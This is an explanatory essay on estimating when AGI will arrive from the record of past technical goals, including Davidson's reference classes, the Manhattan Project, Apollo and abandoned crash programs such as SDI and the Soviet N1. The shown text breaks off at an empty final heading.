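# Ambitious engineering programs and grand technical goals as a guide to when AGI arrives

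## What AGI is and why past technical goals might help date it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued something like it since the 1950s, and estimates of when it will arrive run from "it already has" to "not this century". One way to estimate the date is to project forward the progress of today's AI systems. Another is to look at whether people achieved other technical goals they had announced in advance, such as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, fusion power and a cure for cancer, and how long that took. The comparison is crude, but the outcomes of many such goals are already known.

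### Where the finish line is

The definition above comes from Tom Davidson, who in 2021 tried to use the history of other technologies to estimate when AGI would arrive, while working for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The full-length version, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, adds that a collection of narrower systems working together would also count. A system could qualify without being able to do physical work, such as loading a dishwasher.

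*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) words the definition differently. It draws on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor.

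The two definitions sound alike, but they can give different answers about the same machine. If a lab sold access to a system that did all desk work superbly, but at three times the wage of the people it replaced, the system would be AGI by LEAP's definition but not by Davidson's. If the lab got the cost below the human wage but kept the system to itself, it would meet Davidson's definition but not LEAP's. A cheap commercial system that did 91% of the tasks in every office job and couldn't do the rest would meet LEAP's definition, but whether it met Davidson's would depend on how strictly one reads "virtually any" task.

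The definition of AGI varies even within the LEAP survey. A footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, and it omits the cost limit. The panelists actually forecast the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists.

*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes a third definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition has no price limit, and "most" could mean 51%.

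These differences became a practical matter in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out, and no generally accepted test exists.

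Others would pick quite different dates. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already general. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. People looking at much the same machines can therefore put AGI in 2023, in 2026 or still in the future. A forecast that doesn't say what would count as AGI isn't worth much, because it can't turn out wrong.

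### Forecasting from other people's kitchens

Take a homeowner who wants to know when her new kitchen will be ready. She can list the steps (rip out the old units, move the pipes, fit the cabinets, tile, paint) and add up the days. Forecasters call this the inside view, a term that Davidson takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It tends to go badly. In Eagle Woodworking's *Homeowner expectations for remodels in 2026*, nearly three-quarters of homeowners expected a kitchen remodel to take four weeks or less, while the firm puts the usual time at three to five months. (A firm in the trade has some interest in patient customers, but the gap is large.)

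She could instead take the outside view, which means setting aside her own plan and asking how long other people's kitchens took. The other kitchens are her reference class, the set of past cases she judges similar enough to forecast from. The base rate is how often, or how fast, those kitchens were finished. The renovation site Houzz (2026) found that American kitchen projects in 2025 averaged 5.8 months of construction, so about six months is a better first guess than four weeks.

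The outside view helps because plans tend to be too optimistic. Across all kinds of home renovation, 37% of homeowners in the Houzz survey overspent their budget and 3% came in under it. Whatever a plan leaves out usually adds time and money, and the record of other projects includes the effects of such omissions.

But she still has to choose when to start the clock. Those same kitchens took another 9.5 months of planning on average, so the answer is about six months from when the builders arrive and about fifteen from when she first has the idea. If her house is a century old, other old houses are a better match than the national average, but she'll find far fewer of them. If she asks only people with finished kitchens, she'll miss those who ran out of money halfway. An average also doesn't tell her the chance of being done by Christmas; for that she needs to know how widely the times vary.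 Forecasting AGI involves the same difficulties, and they are worse because there are millions of kitchens but very few projects on the scale of the Moon landing.

### The argument from Dartmouth

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is close to a founding document for AI. In August 1955, it proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They would start from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. The proposers wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. People sometimes mock their optimism, which is a little unfair, because they expected the summer to bring only a significant advance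 on one or more of these problems.

Since 1956, AGI has been a declared goal, a technical aim that people stated in advance and then funded. Other fields have reached some of their declared goals on time and others decades late, and are still pursuing the rest. Unless there is a particular reason to think AGI is easier or harder than those goals, their record should help us estimate how long it will take.

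Davidson makes the idea concrete by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year she hears how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and that AGI has not arrived. She has never seen a chess program or a chatbot. What probability should she give to AGI arriving by some later year? (Davidson's own central answer, as of the start of 2021, was about 8% by the end of 2036.)

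One weak point is the assumption that the field has been aiming at AGI all along. The Dartmouth proposal doesn't define what would count as success or mention cost. Ben Goertzel, another early champion of AGI, told Musser that in the 1990s people who talked about building real thinking machines were taken for nutcases. If most of the field was working on something else then, some of the seventy years since Dartmouth hardly count as years of trying, and the lack of success in those years is weaker evidence that AGI is hard.

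### Two reasons for doubt

The more obvious objection is that the reference class is small and hand-picked. Davidson lists 11 major achievements of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. His examples include going from no knowledge of the strong nuclear force in 1930 to the atomic bomb in 1945, and from no controlled powered flight before 1900 to the Moon landing in 1969. Adding 75 years to 1956 gives 2031.

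Davidson doesn't propose that date, and it shouldn't be taken seriously, because his list includes only successes. It leaves out any field that worked for 75 years and got nowhere. To allow for this, his conservative estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving within the first hundred years of effort. His optimistic estimate, from the same reference class, is 50% within the first fifty years, which would have meant even odds by 2006. The difference between the two estimates is mostly a matter of judgment.

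The choice of class is also a matter of judgment. Davidson concedes that words like "ambitious" and "serious" are vague, and that he chose his classes partly because they gave him usable numbers. His reviewers proposed others, including "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. That class has a much worse record, although it also includes flying to the Moon. Hand-picking probably makes AGI look too close more often than too far, because successes are easier to remember, but someone who thinks first of fusion power will judge AGI to be too far off.

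The other objection is that the inputs to AI grow unusually fast. The number of researchers in the United States rose by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, which Davidson takes as typical of a research field. For AI he prefers 11%, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers over the two decades to 2019, though estimates from other sources ranged from 3% to 21%. Computation grew even faster. Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips, in its largest run ever. If progress depends more on effort than on time, a year of AI research now is worth several ordinary years, and forecasts based on counting years will place AGI too far in the future.

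AI systems have also begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. How much this speeds up the research is harder to say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation of that question, done with high access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading anyway. Still, it is hard to find a parallel among the famous crash programs, since technologies such as the Moon rocket did not help to design themselves.

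The growth in AI's inputs doesn't mean that AGI must be near, because research tends to get harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Through the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, so much of the extra effort only kept progress from slowing. The most important disagreement about whether AGI belongs in the class is probably over how much the growth in inputs speeds up progress.

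### What the isolated forecaster is missing

As of December 2026, AI systems do a fair amount of what the Dartmouth proposers hoped for, though unevenly. They use language, solve problems that only experts could solve before, and help to improve themselves. According to figures that the AGI Society collected, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger internal model generated the proof and Astra formalized and verified it, but the proof had not yet received independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and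 that it lacks a creative spark. On Davidson's definition, this unevenness is the best reason to think AGI has not arrived yet. Some of the people building these systems are discussing how to slow down. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) weighs a proposal that labs adopt common limits on their models' capabilities, and that each lab cross a limit only when it can understand and monitor its models' behavior well enough.

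The woman in isolation would know none of this, and she might wrongly infer from kitchens that AI will also take longer than people expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts, the general public and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much, since what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Eighteen months is a short test, and it covers steps toward AGI rather than AGI itself, but it is evidence against simply adding a delay to every AI forecast. Davidson treats the outside view as a starting point, which a forecaster adjusts as she learns about the technology. There is far more of that evidence now than in 2021, so the starting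 point should count for less.

Making an estimate of this kind, or checking someone else's, takes roughly these steps:

1. Decide which past goals count, and fix a start and a finish for each.
2. Collect their histories, including the goals that people gave up on and the ones they are still pursuing.
3. Measure how late the successes came and how many goals failed.
4. Turn that record into a chance of AGI arriving in a given year.
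5. Correct for effort, because a year of AI research in 2026 contains far more work and computation than a year in 1956.
6. Test the method on goals whose outcome is already known.
7. Combine the result with direct evidence about AI.

The arithmetic in the fourth step is easy. The result of Davidson's calculation depends most on the choice and interpretation of past cases, and next on whether effort is counted in years, researchers or computation.

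## Deciding which goals count and how to date them

In a supplement to his report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, Davidson defined his main reference class as "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build." A goal therefore counts if someone stated it in advance, experts thought it feasible, and a serious, funded effort pursued it. Measuring how long the effort took adds a fourth condition, that people could recognize when the goal had been met.

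### What each rule lets in

Without the first rule, a forecaster tends to work backwards from what exists today, so she finds only successes. She counts electrification and the periodic table, although nobody set out at the start to achieve either. If she tightens the rule and accepts only goals with a published deadline, she is left with crash programs such as the Moon landing. That stricter rule also excludes AGI, because the Dartmouth proposal set no date for a thinking machine.

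Davidson calls a technology "feasible" if a large share of experts say it will eventually be possible and a reasonable share say it may be possible within some decades. Without this rule, immortality and teleportation would count as goals. He argues that AGI qualifies because surveys of AI researchers support it and because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. AGI would not qualify if nearly all experts had to agree, since some researchers regard it as a pipe dream. The test should use the opinions experts held at the time, because anyone can say after a project fails that it was never feasible, and excluding projects on that basis would remove the cases a forecaster most needs.

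Under the funding rule, Davidson counts a year only if a serious field made a sustained effort in it, because a year in which nobody tries gives no evidence of how hard the goal is. For AGI, he points to about forty organizations researching it and to the AI lab DeepMind, which spent $483 million on around 700 employees in 2018. Without this rule, the attempt to fly would date back to the ancient Greeks. Under a much stricter rule that required spending on the scale of the Moon program, DeepMind's 2018 budget would have been far too small to qualify AGI.

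The fourth rule, that a goal should have a clear finish, is hard to apply to AGI, which has no generally accepted test. Mathematical conjectures satisfy it best, since someone states them in advance and a proof settles them. The research group AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures took to resolve, and Davidson estimates from its data a chance of about 1 in 170 that an open one will be resolved in the next year of research. He considers these the best data he has for any class of goals, but also the least informative, because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

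### When to start the clock

Even when a goal clearly belongs in the class, the time it took depends on when one starts counting. The atomic bomb and protein structure prediction (working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence) show how much difference the starting date makes.

| Goal and finish | Start of the clock | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, 1933 | 12 |
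| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Discovery of nuclear fission, 1938 | about 7 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Manhattan Project, 1942 | 3 |
| Protein structure prediction, 2020 | Christian Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, 1972 | 48 |
| Protein structure prediction, 2020 | First CASP, a contest in predicting structures, 1994 | 26 |

All of these dates are valid, but they measure different things. Counting from 1933 gives the time from one physicist's idea to a working weapon, while counting from 1942 gives the time an enormous program took once the basic physics was known. The year 1942 fits the funding rule better, since Szilard had no program supporting him in 1933. The choice is less clear for proteins, because biologists were working on the problem before the contest gave them a regular way to measure progress.

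Dating AGI the same way matters most. The Dartmouth summer project of 1956 resembles Szilard's idea or Anfinsen's lecture much more than it resembles the Manhattan Project. So a forecaster who dates AGI from 1956 should use 12 years for the bomb and 48 for proteins. If she prefers 3 years for the bomb and 26 for proteins, she should look for a later start for AGI too. Comparing seventy years for AGI with three for the bomb makes AI researchers look stuck, in large part because the two counts start from different kinds of events.

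Davidson tried several start dates for AGI. The latest was 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. He also tried 1945, for the first digital computer, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. The earliest was 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. Suppose the chance of success in the first year of trying is 1 in 100. Looking ahead from the start of 2021, his method then gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036:

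- 12% with a start in 2000
- 8.9% with a start in 1956
- 3.3% with a start in 1650
- 0.22% with a start in 5000 BC

In the last figure, a year of Stone Age farming has the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by how much technology advanced in it, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to only 139 modern years, and the estimate rises to 5.0%.

The start date matters even less if AGI looked harder to begin with. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. The dates of past cases deserve more care because they help determine whether the first-year chance should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 300. For the bomb, the possible datings differ by a factor of four.

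### Where to stop it

A technology can reach a first demonstration, then practical use, then wide use, and the gaps between them can be long. Davidson's flight example starts in 1900. The first demonstration came three years later, when the Wright brothers flew in 1903. The example ends after 69 years, in 1969, with the Moon landing and a jumbo jet that could carry 366 passengers. His nuclear example starts in 1930, with a bomb after 15 years and what he counts as the first nuclear power plant after 21.

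Wide use takes the longest to reach, and the choice of end date is the most arbitrary. Davidson counts solar power from the first, very inefficient panel in 1881 to 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, so the first demonstration starts the period rather than ending it. If he had required 10%, the goal would still have been neither reached nor abandoned when he wrote.

Davidson's definition of AGI sets a cost limit but doesn't require anyone to have bought the system, so the end point it sets is close to practical use. Counting other goals as met at their first demonstration will therefore tend to make AGI look too near, and counting them as met only once they are in wide use will make it look too far off.

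### Davidson's eleven examples

Davidson calls this class the most relevant of the four he considers, so the table below lists his examples. The supplement has ten bullet points and gives a mean of 78 years. The report counts 11 examples and gives a median of 75. These figures are consistent if DNA counts twice, since its bullet point has two finishing dates. The spans below have a median of 75 and a mean of 78.2. The last column shows the result of applying the first entry rule, though some of the results are debatable.

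| Example | Dates | Years | A declared goal from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 | No; physicists in 1895 did not know of the electron |
| Atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 | Only in the last few years |
| Periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 | No |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 | No |
| Rapid DNA sequencing, synthesis and editing | 1927–2020 | 93 | No; parts of it became goals later |
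| Most of today's antibiotic classes | 1900–1962 | 62 | Partly; doctors wanted cures, with no set finish |
| Powered flight to Moon landing and jumbo jet | 1900–1969 | 69 | Flight yes, the Moon only from 1961 |
| First general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 | No |
| First solar panel to 2.6% of world electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 | No |
| Electrification of the US and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 | No |
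| First commercial steam engine to 80% of US power | 1712–1860 | 148 | No |

These are odd examples of things that a field was "explicitly trying to build". Several are discoveries rather than technologies. The spans for the last four mostly reflect how long an invention took to spread, and they include the two longest in the set. Without those four, the median falls from 75 years to 69 and the mean from 78 to 61.

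Strict entry rules don't make the list a reliable guide. Only the atomic bomb, counted from 1942, and the Moon landing, counted from President Kennedy's announcement in 1961, clearly meet all four rules. They took three and eight years, and adding their average to 1956 would have put AGI in about 1962. Both were crash programs that succeeded, and a stricter rule can't add the failures that nobody recorded.

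Davidson introduces the list as an "intuition pump" and doesn't claim it is complete. He uses it to argue that research can achieve a great deal in a century, so it would be unreasonable to give AGI almost no chance after a hundred years of sustained work. The examples support that conclusion, but they are much weaker support for any particular number of years.

### The missing failures

Davidson has two replies to the objection that his list holds only successes, though he thinks they answer it only to a small extent.

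The first is that research fields don't usually keep working on a hopeless project for long. If AI researchers have kept up a serious effort for decades, that is some sign that they are onto something, as the people in his examples were. This is a reason to leave out projects that researchers tried briefly and dropped. It is a much weaker reason to leave out goals that a field has pursued for decades without reaching, because researchers persisted with those too. AI researchers also had other reasons to carry on, since a better chess program or speech recognizer was worth having whether or not it led to AGI.

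His other reply is that experts think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the items on the list. That is reasonable, but experts can be right that something is possible and badly wrong about how long it will take. They presumably also thought well of some of the projects that failed.

Davidson takes the mean of 78 years to suggest a first-trial probability (the chance of success in the first year of trying) of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. For his conservative estimate, he divides by three to correct for the missing failures and arrives at 1 in 300. Under his method, a first-year chance of 1 in 100 implies a 50% chance of AGI within a century of effort. At 1 in 300, the chance within a century falls to 25%, and it reaches 50% only after about three centuries.

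Dividing the first-year chance by three would make sense if two comparable efforts had failed for every one that succeeded. Davidson chose three without counting failures, and says the resulting 25% "feels roughly right" to him as a conservative view. If nine efforts had failed for each success, the same reasoning would mean dividing by ten, which gives a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 and only a 9% chance within a century. The list gives no basis for choosing between three and ten.

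He is also cautious because AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, it may need several separate breakthroughs, and fields may do better when they explore freely than when they aim at a goal fixed in advance. The last possibility makes the undeclared cases a more serious problem, since most of his examples came from exploration and AGI is a declared goal. But a third of 1 in 100 is 1 in 300, so these reasons can have done little more than make him start from 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 50.

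### Other classes

Davidson's reviewers suggested four classes besides the ancient ambitions mentioned earlier, and he lists them in a footnote to the version Open Philanthropy published. One is hard business problems. Another is the time from when a technology is first conceived to when it is realized, with computers running from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing and flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Dating goals this way drops the funding rule and lengthens the time counted for flight from three years to more than two thousand.

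The remaining two classes are the process of automation and the growth of the world economy. A forecaster using them would count AGI as arriving when machines do, say, 90% of today's jobs, or when the world's output passes some milestone. She could then extrapolate a trend instead of dating a handful of cases. But she would be dating AGI by its wide use, which could come well after a machine first met Davidson's definition. He says he isn't sure what probabilities any of these classes would give. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of his report, warns that the choice of classes makes "a really big difference" to the conclusions.

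One of Davidson's classes avoids hindsight because it contains the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, whether or not they will succeed. He supposes that ten of them could transform society, and puts the expected number of successes among those ten at less than 0.5 in ten years. But these are his expectations, not results. To get results without hindsight, a forecaster would have to find a list of goals drawn up decades ago, set her rules and dates before looking up what happened, and include every goal on the list.

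## Crash programs: the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and their failed counterparts

People who think a government could reach AGI if it chose to do so tend to cite the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon program. Both succeeded quickly, so a fair comparison also needs programs that governments began with similar ambition and then abandoned.

### The atomic bomb

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942. Physicists already understood that a neutron can split a uranium-235 nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. British physicists had calculated in 1941 that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. But nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction (Enrico Fermi's team did so in Chicago in December 1942), and nobody could separate uranium-235 in bulk from the much more common uranium-238. The other possible fuel, plutonium,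 existed only in traces.

The project's managers didn't know which way of making fuel would work, so in 1942 they backed three methods of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor for making plutonium. They soon dropped one separation method, centrifuges, and later added another. Backing several methods proved wise in 1944, when physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, reorganized the laboratory around a harder design that used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The gun design went ahead with uranium. The plutonium bomb passed its test in July 1945.

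*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), written for the Congressional Research Service, compares the two crash programs with energy research. Stine puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million for work from 1942 to 1944. If the plan was to have a bomb by the end of 1944, the bomb came about half a year late, a slippage ratio (time taken divided by time promised) of about 1.2. The cost was about fifteen times the estimate, although some of the money was spent on work after the first test. In the peak year, spending on the project reached 0.4% of US gross domestic product (GDP).

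### The Moon landing

When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to put a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, American astronauts had spent a total of 15 minutes in space. But the physics was centuries old, the Soviet Union had just sent a man into orbit, and NASA, the US space agency, was already developing the engine for the rocket's first stage. NASA didn't know whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit, whether people could work in weightlessness for more than a week, or whether the lunar soil would support a lander.

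NASA compared three routes to the Moon, mostly on paper. A huge rocket could fly straight to the surface, a ship could be assembled in Earth orbit from parts sent up on several launches, or a small lander could go down from a mother ship circling the Moon. In 1962 NASA chose the small lander and built only that. It then dealt with the unknowns one at a time. Astronauts practiced meeting in Earth orbit on the Gemini flights, robots landed on the Moon to test the soil, and engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the flame would return to burning steadily. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, and the next crew didn't fly until October 1968. Even so, Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline.

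Apollo cost $19.4 billion, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to Stine, who notes that another NASA count gives $25.4 billion. Both figures are fairly close to the $20 billion or so that NASA's head, James Webb, suggested in 1961 after padding his engineers' estimates. Spending on Apollo also peaked at 0.4% of GDP.

Both programs roughly kept to their dates, but for different reasons. The bomb's managers had an almost unlimited budget and spent it on alternative methods, while NASA had a generous estimate and a problem it could divide into pieces at the start.

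### What money bought in energy research

After the 1973 oil embargo, the US government also funded a long effort to develop new energy technology. It spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) through 2008, about as much as it spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. Between 1975 and 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year, roughly Apollo's yearly average, but the spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. Stine reports that people have generally judged the results less successful than those of the other two programs.

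She gives two reasons, apart from money, why Apollo is a poor comparison for energy research. Energy research had at least three goals (a diverse supply, commercial viability and a cleaner environment), and they sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas private buyers had to want the new energy technology at its market price. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986. Energy prices had fallen by then, and the corporation also faced environmental objections, administrative problems and a lack of White House support.

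Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes US and British researchers who argued in 2010 that the Manhattan and Apollo projects could succeed without getting large numbers of people and firms to adopt anything. People have still borrowed the Manhattan Project's name for other goals. A 2009 bill for a "New Manhattan Project" for energy independence listed seven goals, from cheap biofuel to a working fusion reaction. The House rejected it as an amendment, 256 to 172.

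### Three programs that stopped

The US Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946. A reactor would heat the air in its jet engines, so the plane could fly for days without refueling. In 1956 engineers in Idaho ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor, and between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, though ordinary engines powered the plane. But a shield thick enough to protect the crew was too heavy for a plane with useful performance, and nobody had a good way to deal with a crash. The Air Force also kept changing what sort of plane it wanted. Meanwhile, long-range missiles took over most of the bomber's intended job. Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, two months before his Moon speech, after 15 years and about $1 billion. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

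The Soviet Union worked with the same physics as the United States and had a similar plan for reaching the Moon, using a small lander and a mother ship. Its leaders didn't commit to a crewed landing until August 1964, three years after Kennedy, with a target of 1967 or 1968, and they split the money among rival design bureaus. The chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had fallen out with the country's leading maker of rocket engines over which fuel to use, so he turned to a bureau that specialized in aircraft engines. Its rocket engines were small, and the first stage of his N1 rocket needed 30 of them. To save time and money, engineers never test-fired the complete stage on the ground, as NASA did with its rockets. Korolev died in 1966. All four N1 launches failed between 1969 and 1972, and one of them wrecked the launch pad less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed. A new chief designer suspended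 the program in 1974, when an improved rocket was nearly ready to fly. The Americans had already won the race by then, and there was little reason to keep paying for a Soviet landing.

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. An American Physical Society panel reported in 1987 that every candidate beam weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether such weapons could work. The Soviet Union could also counter a defense by adding decoys and warheads, which would cost less than the defense itself. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping a small attack, and the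 Soviet Union collapsed that December. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, after the program had cost about $30 billion. The United States later deployed interceptors against small attacks, but nobody has built the shield that Reagan described.

| Program | Years | Main difficulty | Share of GDP per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–45 | Making enough bomb fuel | 0.4% at peak | Bomb after 3.5 years |
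| Apollo | 1961–69 | Building and testing a very large system | 0.4% at peak | Landing after 8 years |
| Nuclear aircraft | 1946–61 | A shield light enough to fly | About 0.02% on average | Canceled after 15 years |
| Soviet lunar landing | 1964–74 | A reliable heavy rocket | No good figure | Suspended after 10 years |
| SDI | 1983–93 | Weapons that didn't exist, against an enemy who could adapt | Under 0.1% | Ended after 10 years |

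### What separates the two groups

The type of customer explains the trouble with energy research, but not why some of the five programs in the table succeeded and others failed, since each had a single government customer. A government can also lose interest, as the US government did in the nuclear-powered bomber once it had missiles.

A lack of settled science helps to explain why SDI failed, since it depended on weapons that physicists didn't know how to make. It doesn't explain the failure of the N1, which relied on the same physics as the Saturn V. The nuclear bomber is somewhere in between. Its physics was familiar in 1946, but stopping the reactor's radiation required a heavy shield. More money might have bought a better reactor, but it couldn't have changed how much shielding a given amount of radiation required.

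The atomic bomb and Moon landing programs had clear tests of success, since a bomb had to explode and astronauts had to return from the Moon. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had no such test, because whether it worked depended on how many missiles the other side fired. The test for the bomber changed whenever the Air Force changed the specification. The Soviet lunar program failed even though its test was clear.

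The two successes received a much larger share of GDP than the bomber or SDI. Germany had excellent nuclear physicists, but in 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale bomb program, partly because they expected one to take three or four years. The American program showed that this estimate was about right. Still, some of the link between money and success probably runs the other way, since governments spend heavily when engineers can show them a credible plan and stop when the plan looks bad.

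A program seems to need all of these things, plus competent management, and lacking any one of them may be enough to make it fail. I think this is a reasonable reading of five cases, but no more than that. Two successes out of five isn't a 40% base rate, because the failures here are just the best-known ones.

The successful programs took three to eight years, while governments kept the failed ones going for ten to fifteen. This suggests that a crash program still running after a decade is probably in trouble.

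### When a field is ready for a crash program

Levin and Maas's *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) proposes a way to tell in advance whether a crash program could work. The test is whether researchers can break the remaining problem into smaller problems that engineers could work on at the same time. If they can, the field is on what the paper calls a runway, and a very large increase in funding could shorten the wait from more than a decade to a few years. If they can't, most of the money can't be spent usefully.

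If the US government had spent 40% of US GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody had discovered fission and so nobody could have listed the steps needed to build one. By 1942 scientists could list them: enriching the uranium, working the metal and shaping the explosives. The program could then fund the work on each step.

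The test accounts for some of the failures. SDI would have failed it in 1983, since its most ambitious weapons still needed basic research. But the Soviet lunar program would have passed in 1964, when the steps were clear enough that NASA was already carrying them out. The nuclear bomber might well have passed too, because engineers could list the reactor, the shield, the engine and the airframe as separate problems, even though they couldn't solve the shield. A crash program that passes the test is therefore possible but not necessarily likely to succeed.

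Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that AGI has no runway, because it depends on one last theoretical discovery that more funding can't speed up. They think this would be surprising, since large-scale engineering completed the most comparable projects, including the bomb, Apollo and the Large Hadron Collider. All the projects they list succeeded, so this argument has the same problem of leaving out failed projects.

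### Whether AI is ready

Levin and Maas propose six signals that a field has reached the "runway," the stage at which a crash program could greatly speed up progress. As of December 2026, AI does well on some of these signals but badly on the most important one.

| Signal | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can list the remaining sub-problems | No agreed list, and no agreed test for having finished |
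| They know how results depend on inputs | Fairly well for performance on particular tests, poorly for AGI |
| Progress depends on things money can buy | Largely, since chips and power are central |
| Several approaches can run in parallel | Many labs compete, but with similar methods |
| Experiments give quick feedback | Quick for code and mathematics, slow for the largest training runs |
| Well-informed insiders act as if the runway is here | Yes, judging by what they spend |

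The last row has changed most. In 2020 no AI lab had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, and Levin and Maas took this as a sign that the field wasn't ready. They noted that training GPT-3, then the most startling language model, had cost about $12 million, less than the combined cost of a full load of missiles for one F-35 fighter and its pilot's helmet. They also thought private companies couldn't fund a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but companies now spend that much on AI. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, the field looks much closer to a runway than it did in 2020.

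However, spending is weaker evidence that AGI is close than it would be for a bomb, because an unfinished bomb is useless, while a company can earn a good return on AI that never becomes general. Insiders can also misjudge how close they are. Levin and Maas think this happened to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $100 million a year for a decade pursuing something like AGI.

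The missing list of sub-problems is harder to interpret. It could mean that AI still lacks some basic idea, or that AI doesn't need such a list because making the same kind of system larger and training it better improves many abilities at once. Levin and Maas noted in 2020 that if scaling alone was enough, the field was already on the runway. Progress since then has made the second explanation more likely. If a forecaster accepts it and dates the private sprint from about 2023, the durations of the bomb and Apollo programs would imply a finish between 2026 and 2031. But that range assumes success and rests on two cases.

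### Plans for a government AGI project

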